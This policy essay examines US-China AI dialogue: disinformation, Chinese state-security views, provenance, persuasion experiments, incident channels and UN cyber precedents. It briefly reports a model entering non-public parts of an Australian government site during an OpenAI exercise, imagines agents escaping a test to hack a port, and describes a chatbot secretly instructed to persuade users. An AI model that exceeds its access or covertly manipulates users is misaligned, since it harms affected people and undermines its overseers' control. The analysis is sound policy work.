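Less than two weeks after the Ditchley meeting, China and the United States both endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The governments wrote that they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about cases where the most advanced AI "may amplify risks such as disinformation". In the next sentence they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The word "amplify" sets disinformation slightly apart as an old problem that AI could make worse, but the Chinese government still accepted it as a danger of frontier AI in the same paragraph as biotechnology.

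Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, went a little further at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In remarks that Concordia AI published, Tse called for international red lines and suggested basing them on the Beijing list and the Bletchley Declaration. Tse summarised the declaration as a warning about "large-scale disinformation, cybersecurity, and biosecurity", but did not propose wording for a red line on disinformation. The Chinese safety tests Tse then described covered hacking, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, autonomy, chemistry and biology, but not persuasion.

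Bengio's scientific review, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has a section on influence and manipulation. According to IISD, a research institute that follows international policy, the contributors classed this risk as malicious use, along with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. IISD also notes that an advisory panel helps set the scope and reviews drafts, and it lists China but not the United States among the countries on the panel. The review also covers effects on jobs, so not every risk in it is catastrophic. But the contributors link manipulation to loss of control, because an AI system that can manipulate people might use that ability to escape oversight. The IDAIS scientists discussed a closely related danger in Shanghai.

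The Chinese scholars Jia and Wang (2025) described in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* how disinformation could contribute to a war. They examined "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to change how people in another country think, and argued that generative AI lets states and other groups produce material for it quickly and adapt that material faster than people could. In their view, this deepens hostility between countries and makes conflict more likely.

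*深度伪造与国际政治的新图像时代* (Zhang and Xiao, 2025) described a real example. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, a fake video of President Zelensky announcing Ukraine's surrender spread around the world, and hackers put it on live Ukrainian television. Ukraine did not surrender, and Zhang and Xiao thought technical difficulty, social conditions and the precautions of likely targets still limited what deepfakes could do.

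### The "ideological instigator"

China's Ministry of State Security, which runs the country's intelligence service and secret police, takes the same dangers seriously but describes them as threats to the political system. According to *AI: from technology myth to security alarm* (Lan, 2025), a column in the state-run Beijing Review, the ministry calls AI a potential "ideological instigator" that manipulates public opinion and worsens social conflict. For example, it could write masses of emotional posts about a controversial event and pass them off as public opinion. Lan was most frightened that AI could collect the data, gauge people's mood, write the posts and choose the audience without any human involvement.

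An AI safety researcher would recognise that as a worry about autonomous systems. The ministry's remedies, as Lan describes them, include cleaning "contaminated" training data according to official standards. That could remove fabrications, but it also lets officials decide what else counts as contamination.

The ministry had explained some of its reasoning in a July 2025 article, which Global Times summarised in *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025). The ministry accused hostile foreign forces of using deepfakes to cause panic, and warned that AI-generated rumours fill the information gap early in a sensitive incident, when emotions are high. Any government might share those concerns. But the ministry also objected to "ideologically skewed content" and accused foreigners of exploiting gender conflict and labour disputes, subjects that Chinese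 citizens have their own reasons to argue about.

Chen Yixin, the minister, returned to the subject in September 2026 in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, counted six risks on Chen's list:

- threats to political, institutional and ideological security
- cyberattacks
- espionage and data leaks
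- American technology controls and monopolies
- the use of algorithms in governing society
- military uses of AI

Chen put the political threat first and wrote that hostile forces were using generative AI to "fabricate political rumors" cheaply and in large quantities. The warning about cyberattacks would have fitted easily into the IDAIS statement from London. The list in Martin's account does not include an AI system escaping human control, although a new version of the Cyberspace Administration's governance framework, released the next day, treats loss of control as a core risk. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report on the same article, describes Chen's view of safety as mainly about political control, technological independence and foreign rivals.

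Part of the harm Chen has in mind is the Communist Party losing power. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), a partial translation with commentary, summarises the ministry's fear that networks could threaten the party's leadership and the socialist system by producing cheap, convincing discourse that appears human. Foreign scientists can hardly promise to help keep the party in power, as they could promise to help prevent a pandemic in China.

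Western institutions have similar worries about their own political systems. Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), from a European centre that studies covert threats, discusses Chinese and Russian uses of AI and urges liberal democracies to protect their "democratic processes". OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people who used ChatGPT to write social media posts while posing as Americans. OpenAI thought they probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. Each country therefore has reason to fear such operations and to suspect the other's government, among others, of running them.

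### False, illegitimate or merely unwelcome

The danger of a virus does not depend on what anyone thinks of the Communist Party, but a regulator deciding whether a message is harmful may have to judge whether it is false, whether someone is spreading it by illegitimate means, or whether it is only unwelcome to people in power. Most governments would find some of China's enforcement cases easy to decide, but not all of them.

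In August 2026 the police publicised 15 cases of false information about floods and other disasters, according to Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China's cybersecurity authority reveals* (2026). A man in Shenzhen had used AI to alter official typhoon notices, which interfered with disaster relief, and few people would defend what he did. But the police also punished people for AI-made posts, one of which showed a food courier clinging to a pole during the typhoon with ten deliveries still to complete. The scene was false, but it was also a comment on how delivery companies treat their workers, and the ministry had already named labour disputes as a subject that foreigners exploit.

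The bridge case in Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) is easier. A man who wanted more followers caused panic by posting a fake video of the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie collapsing under tourists. The police handled more than 170 cases of AI-generated rumours in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026), but that total does not separate cases like the bridge from cases like the courier.

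The ministry itself sometimes mixes the categories. It listed false information, fabricated narratives and "biased viewpoints" as pollution in AI training data (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*), although a viewpoint can be biased without containing a false statement. In January 2026 the ministry also warned about popular history posts and videos that challenge the official account of China's past (Resham, 2026, *China's MSS Flags Online History Narratives As Security Issue*). That warning could apply to accurate history, and it covered online content in general, whether or not AI produced it.

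The people posing as Americans could have posted accurate news and still deceived readers about who was speaking, so falsehood is not the only possible objection. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to separate manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness, from rational persuasion by honest argument. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to draw the line in practice. It also calls truth "a thorny concept" for a developer who wants to train a model to be truthful.

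These distinctions also exist in China. Zhang and Xiao divided deepfakes into propaganda, entertainment, criticism and deception, and thought that only the deceptive kind sets out to mislead. They wrote that a deepfake made as criticism can help an audience understand the real world. The police cases show that this distinction would be hard to apply to the video of the courier.

### Three ways of handling the problem

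Suppose Chinese and American warships are facing each other at sea, and a deepfake video spreads online in which a Chinese admiral appears to order an attack. Scientists and governments could have prepared for this in at least three ways.

One option is to leave political content out, as the IDAIS scientists did in their red lines. This lets them sign statements about pathogens without discussing elections or arguing about truth or censorship. But the red lines would not help in the case of the admiral, because none of them covers a system that makes a deceptive video when somebody asks for one. This approach also leaves political content largely to officials such as Chen, who put the party's security first.

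**Dialogues could keep to provenance, meaning where content came from.** This is arguably the most neutral topic, because an engineer can ask whether an AI system made a video without judging whether the video is fair. Siddiqui and colleagues set aside topics they considered too sensitive for the two countries, but still recommended that companies discuss provenance. Chinese rules already require labels on AI-generated material.

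Several technical methods can help establish the provenance of a recording or other material. A developer can watermark everything its model produces, or keep a log of the model's output and compare suspicious material with it. Manufacturers can build cameras that add a digital signature to each genuine recording. Provenance can protect real evidence as well as expose fakes. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes a case in which a signature would have helped, where a man falsely claimed that a car company's genuine video was AI-generated.

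The main drawback of provenance is that it doesn't show whether a video is misleading, which is what people care about. A labelled video can still mislead, and so can a genuine one if someone lies about when it was filmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that labels had not proved effective at reducing manipulation. It also cited a study in which deepfake detectors performed about 50% worse on real cases than on the usual tests. Openly available models are a particular problem because what people make with them is harder to trace.

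Labeling can also be too slow. In an article from East View Press, the head of content safety at a Chinese news platform says AI-generated images and videos may go unflagged for hours. The same article describes an account that produced 4,000 to 7,000 fabricated news items a day. In the naval example, a label that appears after three hours could be too late. Provenance is not perfectly neutral either. Logs of what people ask a model to produce raise privacy concerns, and a system that traces fakes to their makers can also identify a dissident who made a satirical video.

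The US and China could agree on a few specific cases. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the two governments held their first official talks on AI in 2024, describes what such an agreement might cover. The paper, which grew out of Brookings' Track II dialogue with Tsinghua University, recommends that both countries set "clear guidelines early on" for AI-generated media in political processes. Its questions for the governments include how to establish the origin and purpose of a deepfake that interferes in an election or undermines confidence in leaders, how to label AI output, what limits to place on a state's own information operations, and which channels to use when a fake from one country starts to circulate in the other.

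The proposal is closer to a list of questions than a draft agreement. The commentary reports several points on which the American and Chinese teams agreed, including human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Political media is not one of those points but appears later as an issue the governments will have to deal with, so it is unclear whether the Tsinghua team endorsed the guidelines.

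A channel for clarifying deepfakes would be the most useful of the three approaches in the naval example. American officials could ask whether the admiral gave the order, and their Chinese counterparts would know. Because the question is factual, neither government would have to define disinformation or discuss censorship, and each would also want the other to believe the answer.

The same approach is harder to apply to more political cases. A ban on interfering in elections would protect the United States more than China, which has no competitive national elections. A ban on undermining confidence in leaders would protect the Communist Party from ordinary criticism and conflict with American protections for speech. A government may also have spread the false story itself. Taiwan's defence ministry counted 46 pieces of disinformation during Chinese military exercises around the island one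 December, according to Domino Theory. In one, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times spread a false report that the Chinese coast guard had put Taiwanese ports under quarantine. Asking Beijing to clarify such a story would test whether the channel was useful.

### How persuasive is AI?

If AI could easily change what millions of people believe, leaving political manipulation off the agenda would be a serious mistake. Laboratory results look alarming. In the largest experiment listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with 76,977 participants, AI moved agreement with political positions by 12 percentage points. In another, with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda had an effect of 21.2 points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda written by people. Larger models are modestly more persuasive, in one study by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in the computing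 power used for training.

AI can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some participants talked to a chatbot that urged them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, while others talked to one about a neutral topic. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. To count as signing, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

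The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A propagandist might therefore gain more by mobilising sympathisers than by converting opponents, and opinion surveys would not detect the result. But Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and doubted that anyone could easily get so much attention outside a paid survey.

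The best test of that doubt is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in three American states. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for another eight weeks:

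- one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation
- one group used an ordinary chatbot
- one group used the ordinary chatbot and then, at the end, had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
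|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. One reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economics, 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw basic income mentioned. Rarity doesn't explain the whole difference, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, yet their views shifted no further. A passing remark also seems to be much less persuasive than a whole conversation.

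Participants who used the secretly persuasive chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers. Velez and colleagues suggested that independent auditors could catch such a company by checking whether its chatbot's answers to the same questions became more political.

These results make it harder to argue that a chatbot company could quietly swing an election, but they do not rule it out. The confidence interval includes a shift of more than three points, which would decide many close races. The researchers chose a subject on which people's views should be easy to change, so the effect might be smaller on abortion or immigration. But they only changed the chatbot's instructions, and the effect might be larger if a company trained the model itself to persuade.

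The experiment also took place in a country where people can get other opinions elsewhere. In China, every public chatbot must follow the same content rules, so a user who switches to another may hear much the same thing. Velez and colleagues did not test that situation, so the small effect they found is not a reason to expect a small effect there.

Real-world evidence was also fairly reassuring at the start of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread or more effective than material written by people. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. The report noted that getting people to see a message often costs more than producing it, and AI does not remove that cost.

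A deepfake in a military crisis is different because it only has to deceive a few officials, or frighten enough of the public to put pressure on them, before someone can show that it is false. It does not have to change anyone's political views or reach millions of people. None of these experiments tested such a situation, so the case for worrying about it rests on how little time the officials would have.

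## What happened when the two governments took up the same agenda?

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risk in May 2024 and did not formally do so again until September 2026. American officials have since proposed discussing dangers close to those on the scientists' list: AI agents that nobody can control, and the use of hacking and biological weapons by non-state groups. The two governments have also taken up military AI, which the scientists largely avoided. Content security is not among the reported topics or the reported disputes, which have been about chips, stolen technology and who is ahead. This weakens the argument that leaving political content out was decisive, but does not refute it, because officials would be unlikely to argue about content security if nobody had raised it.

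| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Envoys in Geneva | An exchange of views, with no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | People should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | A promise to start a government dialogue |
| September 2026 | Trade negotiators in the United States | First session on AI |
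| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions, by the American account |

### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi arranged the Geneva talks when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, a month after the scientists met at Ditchley. The envoys met in private, and each government published its own summary the next day.

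According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article that looks back at the talks, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China. The agencies that usually negotiate on AI had supporting roles, including the Cyberspace Administration, which is responsible for content security. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. Geopolitechs concluded that Chinese officials saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had, while the Americans saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

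Each delegation complained about the other side. Adrienne Watson, a spokesperson for the National Security Council, said the Americans had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". SecurityWeek's *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites ‘Misuse’ of AI by China* noted that Watson did not say what kind of misuse. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said its delegation had taken "a stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure". The United States was already limiting exports of advanced chips to China, and in August 2023 Biden had ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI.

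Geopolitechs thought "misuse" probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, though the American officials could also have meant hacking. If Geopolitechs is right, the officials raised at their first meeting topics that the IDAIS scientists have left out of their statements. But they would have been objecting to how the Chinese state uses AI on its citizens, which is different from negotiating over what a chatbot may say.

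Both governments called the Geneva talks constructive. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told reporters that the talks' success would depend on whether they continued, and by that test they did badly. They may have helped lead Biden and Xi to affirm, in Lima that November, that people should control decisions about using nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety China, credits the Geneva talks with this. The timing fits, but experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had reached the same position by then, so the Geneva talks were probably not the only influence.

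After President Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration showed little interest in reviving the talks, according to Geopolitechs. When the two governments negotiated about AI, they mostly discussed chips and computing power.

### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 ended the gap. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue, but did not say what it would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to make sure that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". The London scientists had made such groups their main subject a month earlier. Bessent may have known of their statement, but he also mentioned the sudden jump in ability of Mythos, an Anthropic model, which would be enough to explain his concern.

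The scientists wanted developers to test dangerous models and sometimes delay them, whereas Bessent talked about keeping the models out of the wrong hands. Many of the strongest models that anyone can download are Chinese, so strictly pursuing Bessent's aim would heavily affect Chinese companies.

Before the summit, China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety and compared it to checking a car's brakes before setting off. This suggested a broader agenda that could include almost any safety problem.

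Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but the first session took place about four months later, in September, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry announced it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent described the wider meeting as successful in CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, but in 2026 tariff negotiators took up the subject first. They meet regularly and have a reason to keep their meetings friendly, but they also have other issues to bargain over.

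The Washington summit a few days later gave the talks a formal basis. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh, in a three-sentence entry. According to the entry, the two governments would hold a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to AI", hold the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents.

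The ministry didn't specify any risks. Chinese officials could raise political content under this wording, since Framework 2.0 includes it, but they have shown no sign yet of wanting to.

American officials were more specific. Bessent said future talks could cover how to respond to uncontrollable autonomous agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). These topics combine the main concerns of the IDAIS meetings in Shanghai and London.

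The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two leaders had chosen that term, but the Chinese ministry calls it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, stressed in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating, even though the summit had produced no major breakthrough.

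### Did the November round take place?

On 10 November, Bessent set out what American officials expected from Trump and Xi's upcoming meeting in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), officials would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", and would continue work on the incident channel. A week later, the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue.

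Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The report does not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held the promised November exchange or counted the leaders' meeting as that exchange.

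The agreement goes further than the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, but its scope is uncertain. Bessent first referred to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The first promise would be much broader, because armed forces make thousands of minor decisions a day, such as which drone to send where. A Chinese text would help to clarify which promise Xi thought he was making.

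Guest and colleagues had advised unofficial dialogues not to dwell on military AI, so it is still surprising that the two leaders discussed it. A highly sensitive topic can therefore reach the official agenda if both governments fear the same accident.

### What did the officials argue about?

Chips caused the most visible friction. By the May summit the United States had eased some controls, for example on Nvidia's H200 chip, but kept strict limits on the most advanced chips, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. In Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that progress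 was much easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls.

The two governments also distrust each other over AI models. Before the May summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A similar dispute over commercial hacking led to a joint pledge in 2015. In the interview where he praised the military agreement, Bessent said "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

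Asked on Fox News in May about joint guardrails with China, Trump said it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other", though he added that he wanted some. In September he again said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The two governments also disagree, less openly, about where countries should make rules for AI. Asked whether talks with the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide, the Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In 2024 the American delegation did not endorse a central role for the United Nations.

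None of these disputes is about what chatbots may say. Leaving political content out of the talks was not enough to make agreement easy. The talks stopped for two years and produced few commitments when they resumed, which suggests that political content was not the main obstacle to cooperation.

It is harder to judge whether leaving out political content was necessary. A Chinese request for limits on criticism of the Communist Party, or an American demand that China stop censoring its models, might have ended the talks at once. But officials met in Shenzhen in the same week as the new chip restrictions, which shows that they can keep talking through a serious dispute. The Geneva meeting is the closest thing to a test, if the Americans did complain about surveillance and human rights there. It stayed civil but nothing followed, so it could support either view.

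### How American speech law limits a bargain

There may also be little to negotiate on content. The legal scholar Karman Lucero has argued that American speech law leaves officials in Washington little to offer. The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from banning most political speech, including much false speech. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. A treaty would not remove these limits, because treaties must also comply with the Constitution.

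If Chinese negotiators offered tighter controls on dangerous biology in exchange for American chatbots no longer supporting Taiwanese independence, even an American president who liked the deal could not lawfully force the companies to comply. Chinese officials also have little need to ask, since they can already block foreign services and make domestic companies follow their rules.

American officials could still make promises about their own conduct. The First Amendment protects people from the government, so it doesn't stop the government from agreeing that its agencies won't publish fake videos of Chinese leaders. Fraud is also illegal in both countries, with or without AI. Lucero's argument therefore rules out a bargain over rules for private speech, but not every agreement on deceptive content.

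The argument explains the officials' agenda better than the scientists'. Speech law does not limit what scientists in a Track II meeting may recommend.

### How wide should the official agenda be?

Most of the published advice favours starting small. MacCarthy and Schonander argue for a narrow technical exchange, and Kimmel argues for beginning with the most tractable areas. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hold back even that (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

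Several Chinese scholars gave similar advice around the May summit, and AI Safety China summarised their views. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and preferred "narrow, issue-specific areas where interests overlap and risks are clearly shared". Examples include exchanges on testing, exercises in which officials rehearse a crisis, and talks about terminology, which could cover the several meanings of *anquan*.

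Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wanted a "bounded scope", which included cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control, the protection of essential infrastructure, and AI in nuclear command. But Cai most wanted to keep American politics out. Cai warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers, and said China would not accept risk rules written by the United States alone. Americans and Chinese scholars who call for talks free of politics may therefore want to exclude different things, such as censorship for the Americans and export controls for the Chinese.

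Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's, proposed a much longer agenda that also covers jobs, climate change, public health and ethics. Sun listed deepfakes as a danger that crosses borders, and Cai suggested that the two countries exchange methods for detecting them and tracing where content comes from. These scholars do not speak for the government, but their proposals suggest that Chinese experts see the technical side of deceptive content as safe to discuss. None of the proposals in the summary would have the two governments discuss what a model may say about politics.

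Technical subjects are sometimes harder to discuss than others. Anyone who runs a good test of whether a model can break into a power grid also learns something about how to break into one, and American officials who accuse Chinese entities of stealing AI have a reason not to share such a test. A warning about an accident reveals much less, which may be why the governments agreed on an incident channel before they agreed on any exchange of tests.

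### Two incidents and one channel

Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

A group of AI agents could escape from a test at an American company and break into the computers of a Chinese port. A milder incident happened in June 2026, when a model in an internal exercise at OpenAI entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen any individual's records.

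The port's engineers can see that someone is attacking from American addresses, but they can't tell a runaway test from an intelligence operation. Xiao warned about this kind of confusion. If the company tells American officials, those officials can use the channel to explain when the break-in began and which machines it affected. They can also explain that nobody ordered it and that the company has shut the agents down. The engineers can check some of this themselves, because the times should match their records and the attack should stop.

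Both governments would surely call this an incident, but it would still test their trust in each other. Chinese officials might suspect that the runaway agents were a cover story for spying. American officials might hesitate to admit the failure or reveal which flaw the agents had used. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

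Suppose people in China get around the national internet controls and ask the same company's chatbot to write thousands of posts commemorating the 1989 Tiananmen killings, and it does exactly that.

| | Agents break into a port | Chatbot writes banned posts |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system do something nobody asked for? | yes | no |
| Would it be illegal in China? | yes | yes |
| Would it be illegal in the United States, if a person did it? | yes | no |
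| Would American officials send an alert? | probably | no |

China's Interim Measures would require a provider to report such output to the authorities. For American officials there would be nothing to report.

Bessent's description of the channel would exclude the second case. According to EconoTimes, he wants each government to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. The chatbot is American, so American officials would decide whether to send a warning, and they would see only lawful speech. The Chinese text refers simply to "AI incidents", with no such limit. Chinese officials could therefore use the channel to complain about the posts and correctly say they were following the agreement.

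A few complaints of this kind would do little harm, but if they became routine, the Americans on duty might come to expect them and respond slowly when Chinese officials reported a real break-in.

The negotiators could avoid this without mentioning censorship by defining an incident as an AI system entering computers without permission or putting lives at risk. That definition would exclude the posts, which would count if an incident were any serious breach of either country's law. It would still cover an agent that, without being asked, floods Chinese social media with false evacuation orders during a typhoon, because people could die. Officials could report that incident without deciding what anyone may say about politics.

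## What do earlier talks between rivals show about leaving political disputes aside?

Rivals have often agreed on how to limit a shared danger without settling their political differences. The disputes they left out usually came back, in another forum or as an argument over a vague word in the agreement, but seldom undid the agreement itself. The United Nations talks on cyberspace are the closest precedent for AI, because Russia and China wanted to treat political content as a security issue there too. The Helsinki agreement of 1975 is the best evidence for a wider agenda, since it covered both military security and human rights.

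| Case | Dispute left out | What the parties agreed | Did the dispute come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN expert groups, 2013 and 2015 | control of online content | voluntary norms on cyberattacks | yes, in the General Assembly |
| Obama–Xi pledge, 2015 | spying for national security | no commercial cyber theft | yes, as a dispute over intent |
| UN cybercrime convention, 2024 | political speech as a crime | eleven offences, such as hacking and fraud | partly, through a clause on "serious" crimes |
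| Pugwash conferences, from 1957 | communism against capitalism | the need to control nuclear weapons | it continued outside the meetings |
| US and Soviet academies, from 1981 | human rights | closed talks on arms control | it continued through other contacts |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | none of the main ones | borders, security and human rights together | not applicable |

### Information security or cybersecurity?

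Western diplomats at the UN used "cybersecurity" to mean protecting computers, networks and data, while Russian and Chinese diplomats preferred "information security", which also covers what people read and write online. The difference is much like the one between "safety" and *anquan*, but the diplomats argued about it openly for years.

Russia took the subject of information security to the UN General Assembly in 1998, and *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) traces what followed. The threats Russia identified included the use of information to "undermine the political, economic and social system of other States". Russia made little progress at the UN at first, so it developed the idea in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group that then consisted of Russia, China and four Central Asian countries. The group signed an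 agreement on information security in 2009. In 2011 China, Russia and two other members proposed a code of conduct to the UN along the same lines, and all six proposed a revised version in 2015.

Governments appointed experts to a series of UN groups on cyberattacks. Each group had to reach consensus, and the first failed to do so in 2005. During the second, the United States joined Russia in proposing voluntary norms, partly to prevent a treaty, according to *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026).

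This approach led to agreement on how states should behave online. Experts from 15 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013) that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. Two years later, a group from 20 countries recommended eleven norms in another United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), including that states should not unlawfully damage critical infrastructure that serves the public or attack another country's computer emergency teams. The experts also wanted governments to name contacts for serious incidents, much as American and Chinese officials agreed to do for AI in September 2026.

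Both groups merely "noted" the code of conduct. They mostly wrote about the security of "ICTs" (information and communications technologies), which let them avoid choosing between the two rival terms. But they did include some political content. The 2013 group put a paragraph on state sovereignty directly before one on human rights, and the 2015 group asked states to respect freedom of expression and privacy online. Each government could emphasise the paragraph it liked, which made this what Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement. The experts, who represented governments, said more about human rights than the IDAIS scientists have in five statements.

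### The dispute moves to another forum

Russia and China kept pressing the issue of online content. McKune argued that the Shanghai group's members were seeking practical rules about hostile acts between states in the expert groups and bilateral talks, while also using the General Assembly to seek wider acceptance of a government's right to control what its citizens do online.

The revisions to their code fit that interpretation. In 2011 the sponsors had made online rights subject to national law, which critics could easily attack. In 2015 they instead cited an international human rights treaty, but mainly quoted its list of permitted restrictions on speech and did not mention privacy. China also pointed to the code when other countries accused it of hacking.

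In 2018, the UN General Assembly resolution *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* put the experts' norms and the language about content in one document. Its operative part endorsed 13 norms based on the experts' reports. Its preamble affirmed that states have a "right and duty" to combat "false or distorted news" that could count as interference in another country's affairs, and recognised a duty to abstain from "hostile propaganda". The resolution also set up a working group, open to all UN members, that could change the norms "if necessary".

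The norms outlasted the dispute. Pavlova and colleagues describe them as the basis for later UN work, including a permanent forum that held its first organisational session in March 2026. According to Painter's article, when Russia submitted a draft treaty on information security in 2023, only Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria supported it. Painter, formerly the State Department's chief cyber diplomat, is not neutral and urges democracies to resist Russia, but the list of supporters is on record.

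Weak enforcement damaged the norms more than political content did. According to Pavlova and colleagues, a later consensus report omitted a paragraph on states' responsibility for hackers who act for them because China demanded its removal. Even universally accepted norms are of limited use if a government can evade them by hiring outside hackers.

### A treaty without the content offences

The UN cybercrime convention is a harder test, because Russia started the process and wanted the treaty to cover content. The United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union's members opposed starting negotiations, but took part after the General Assembly voted in 2019 to begin them.

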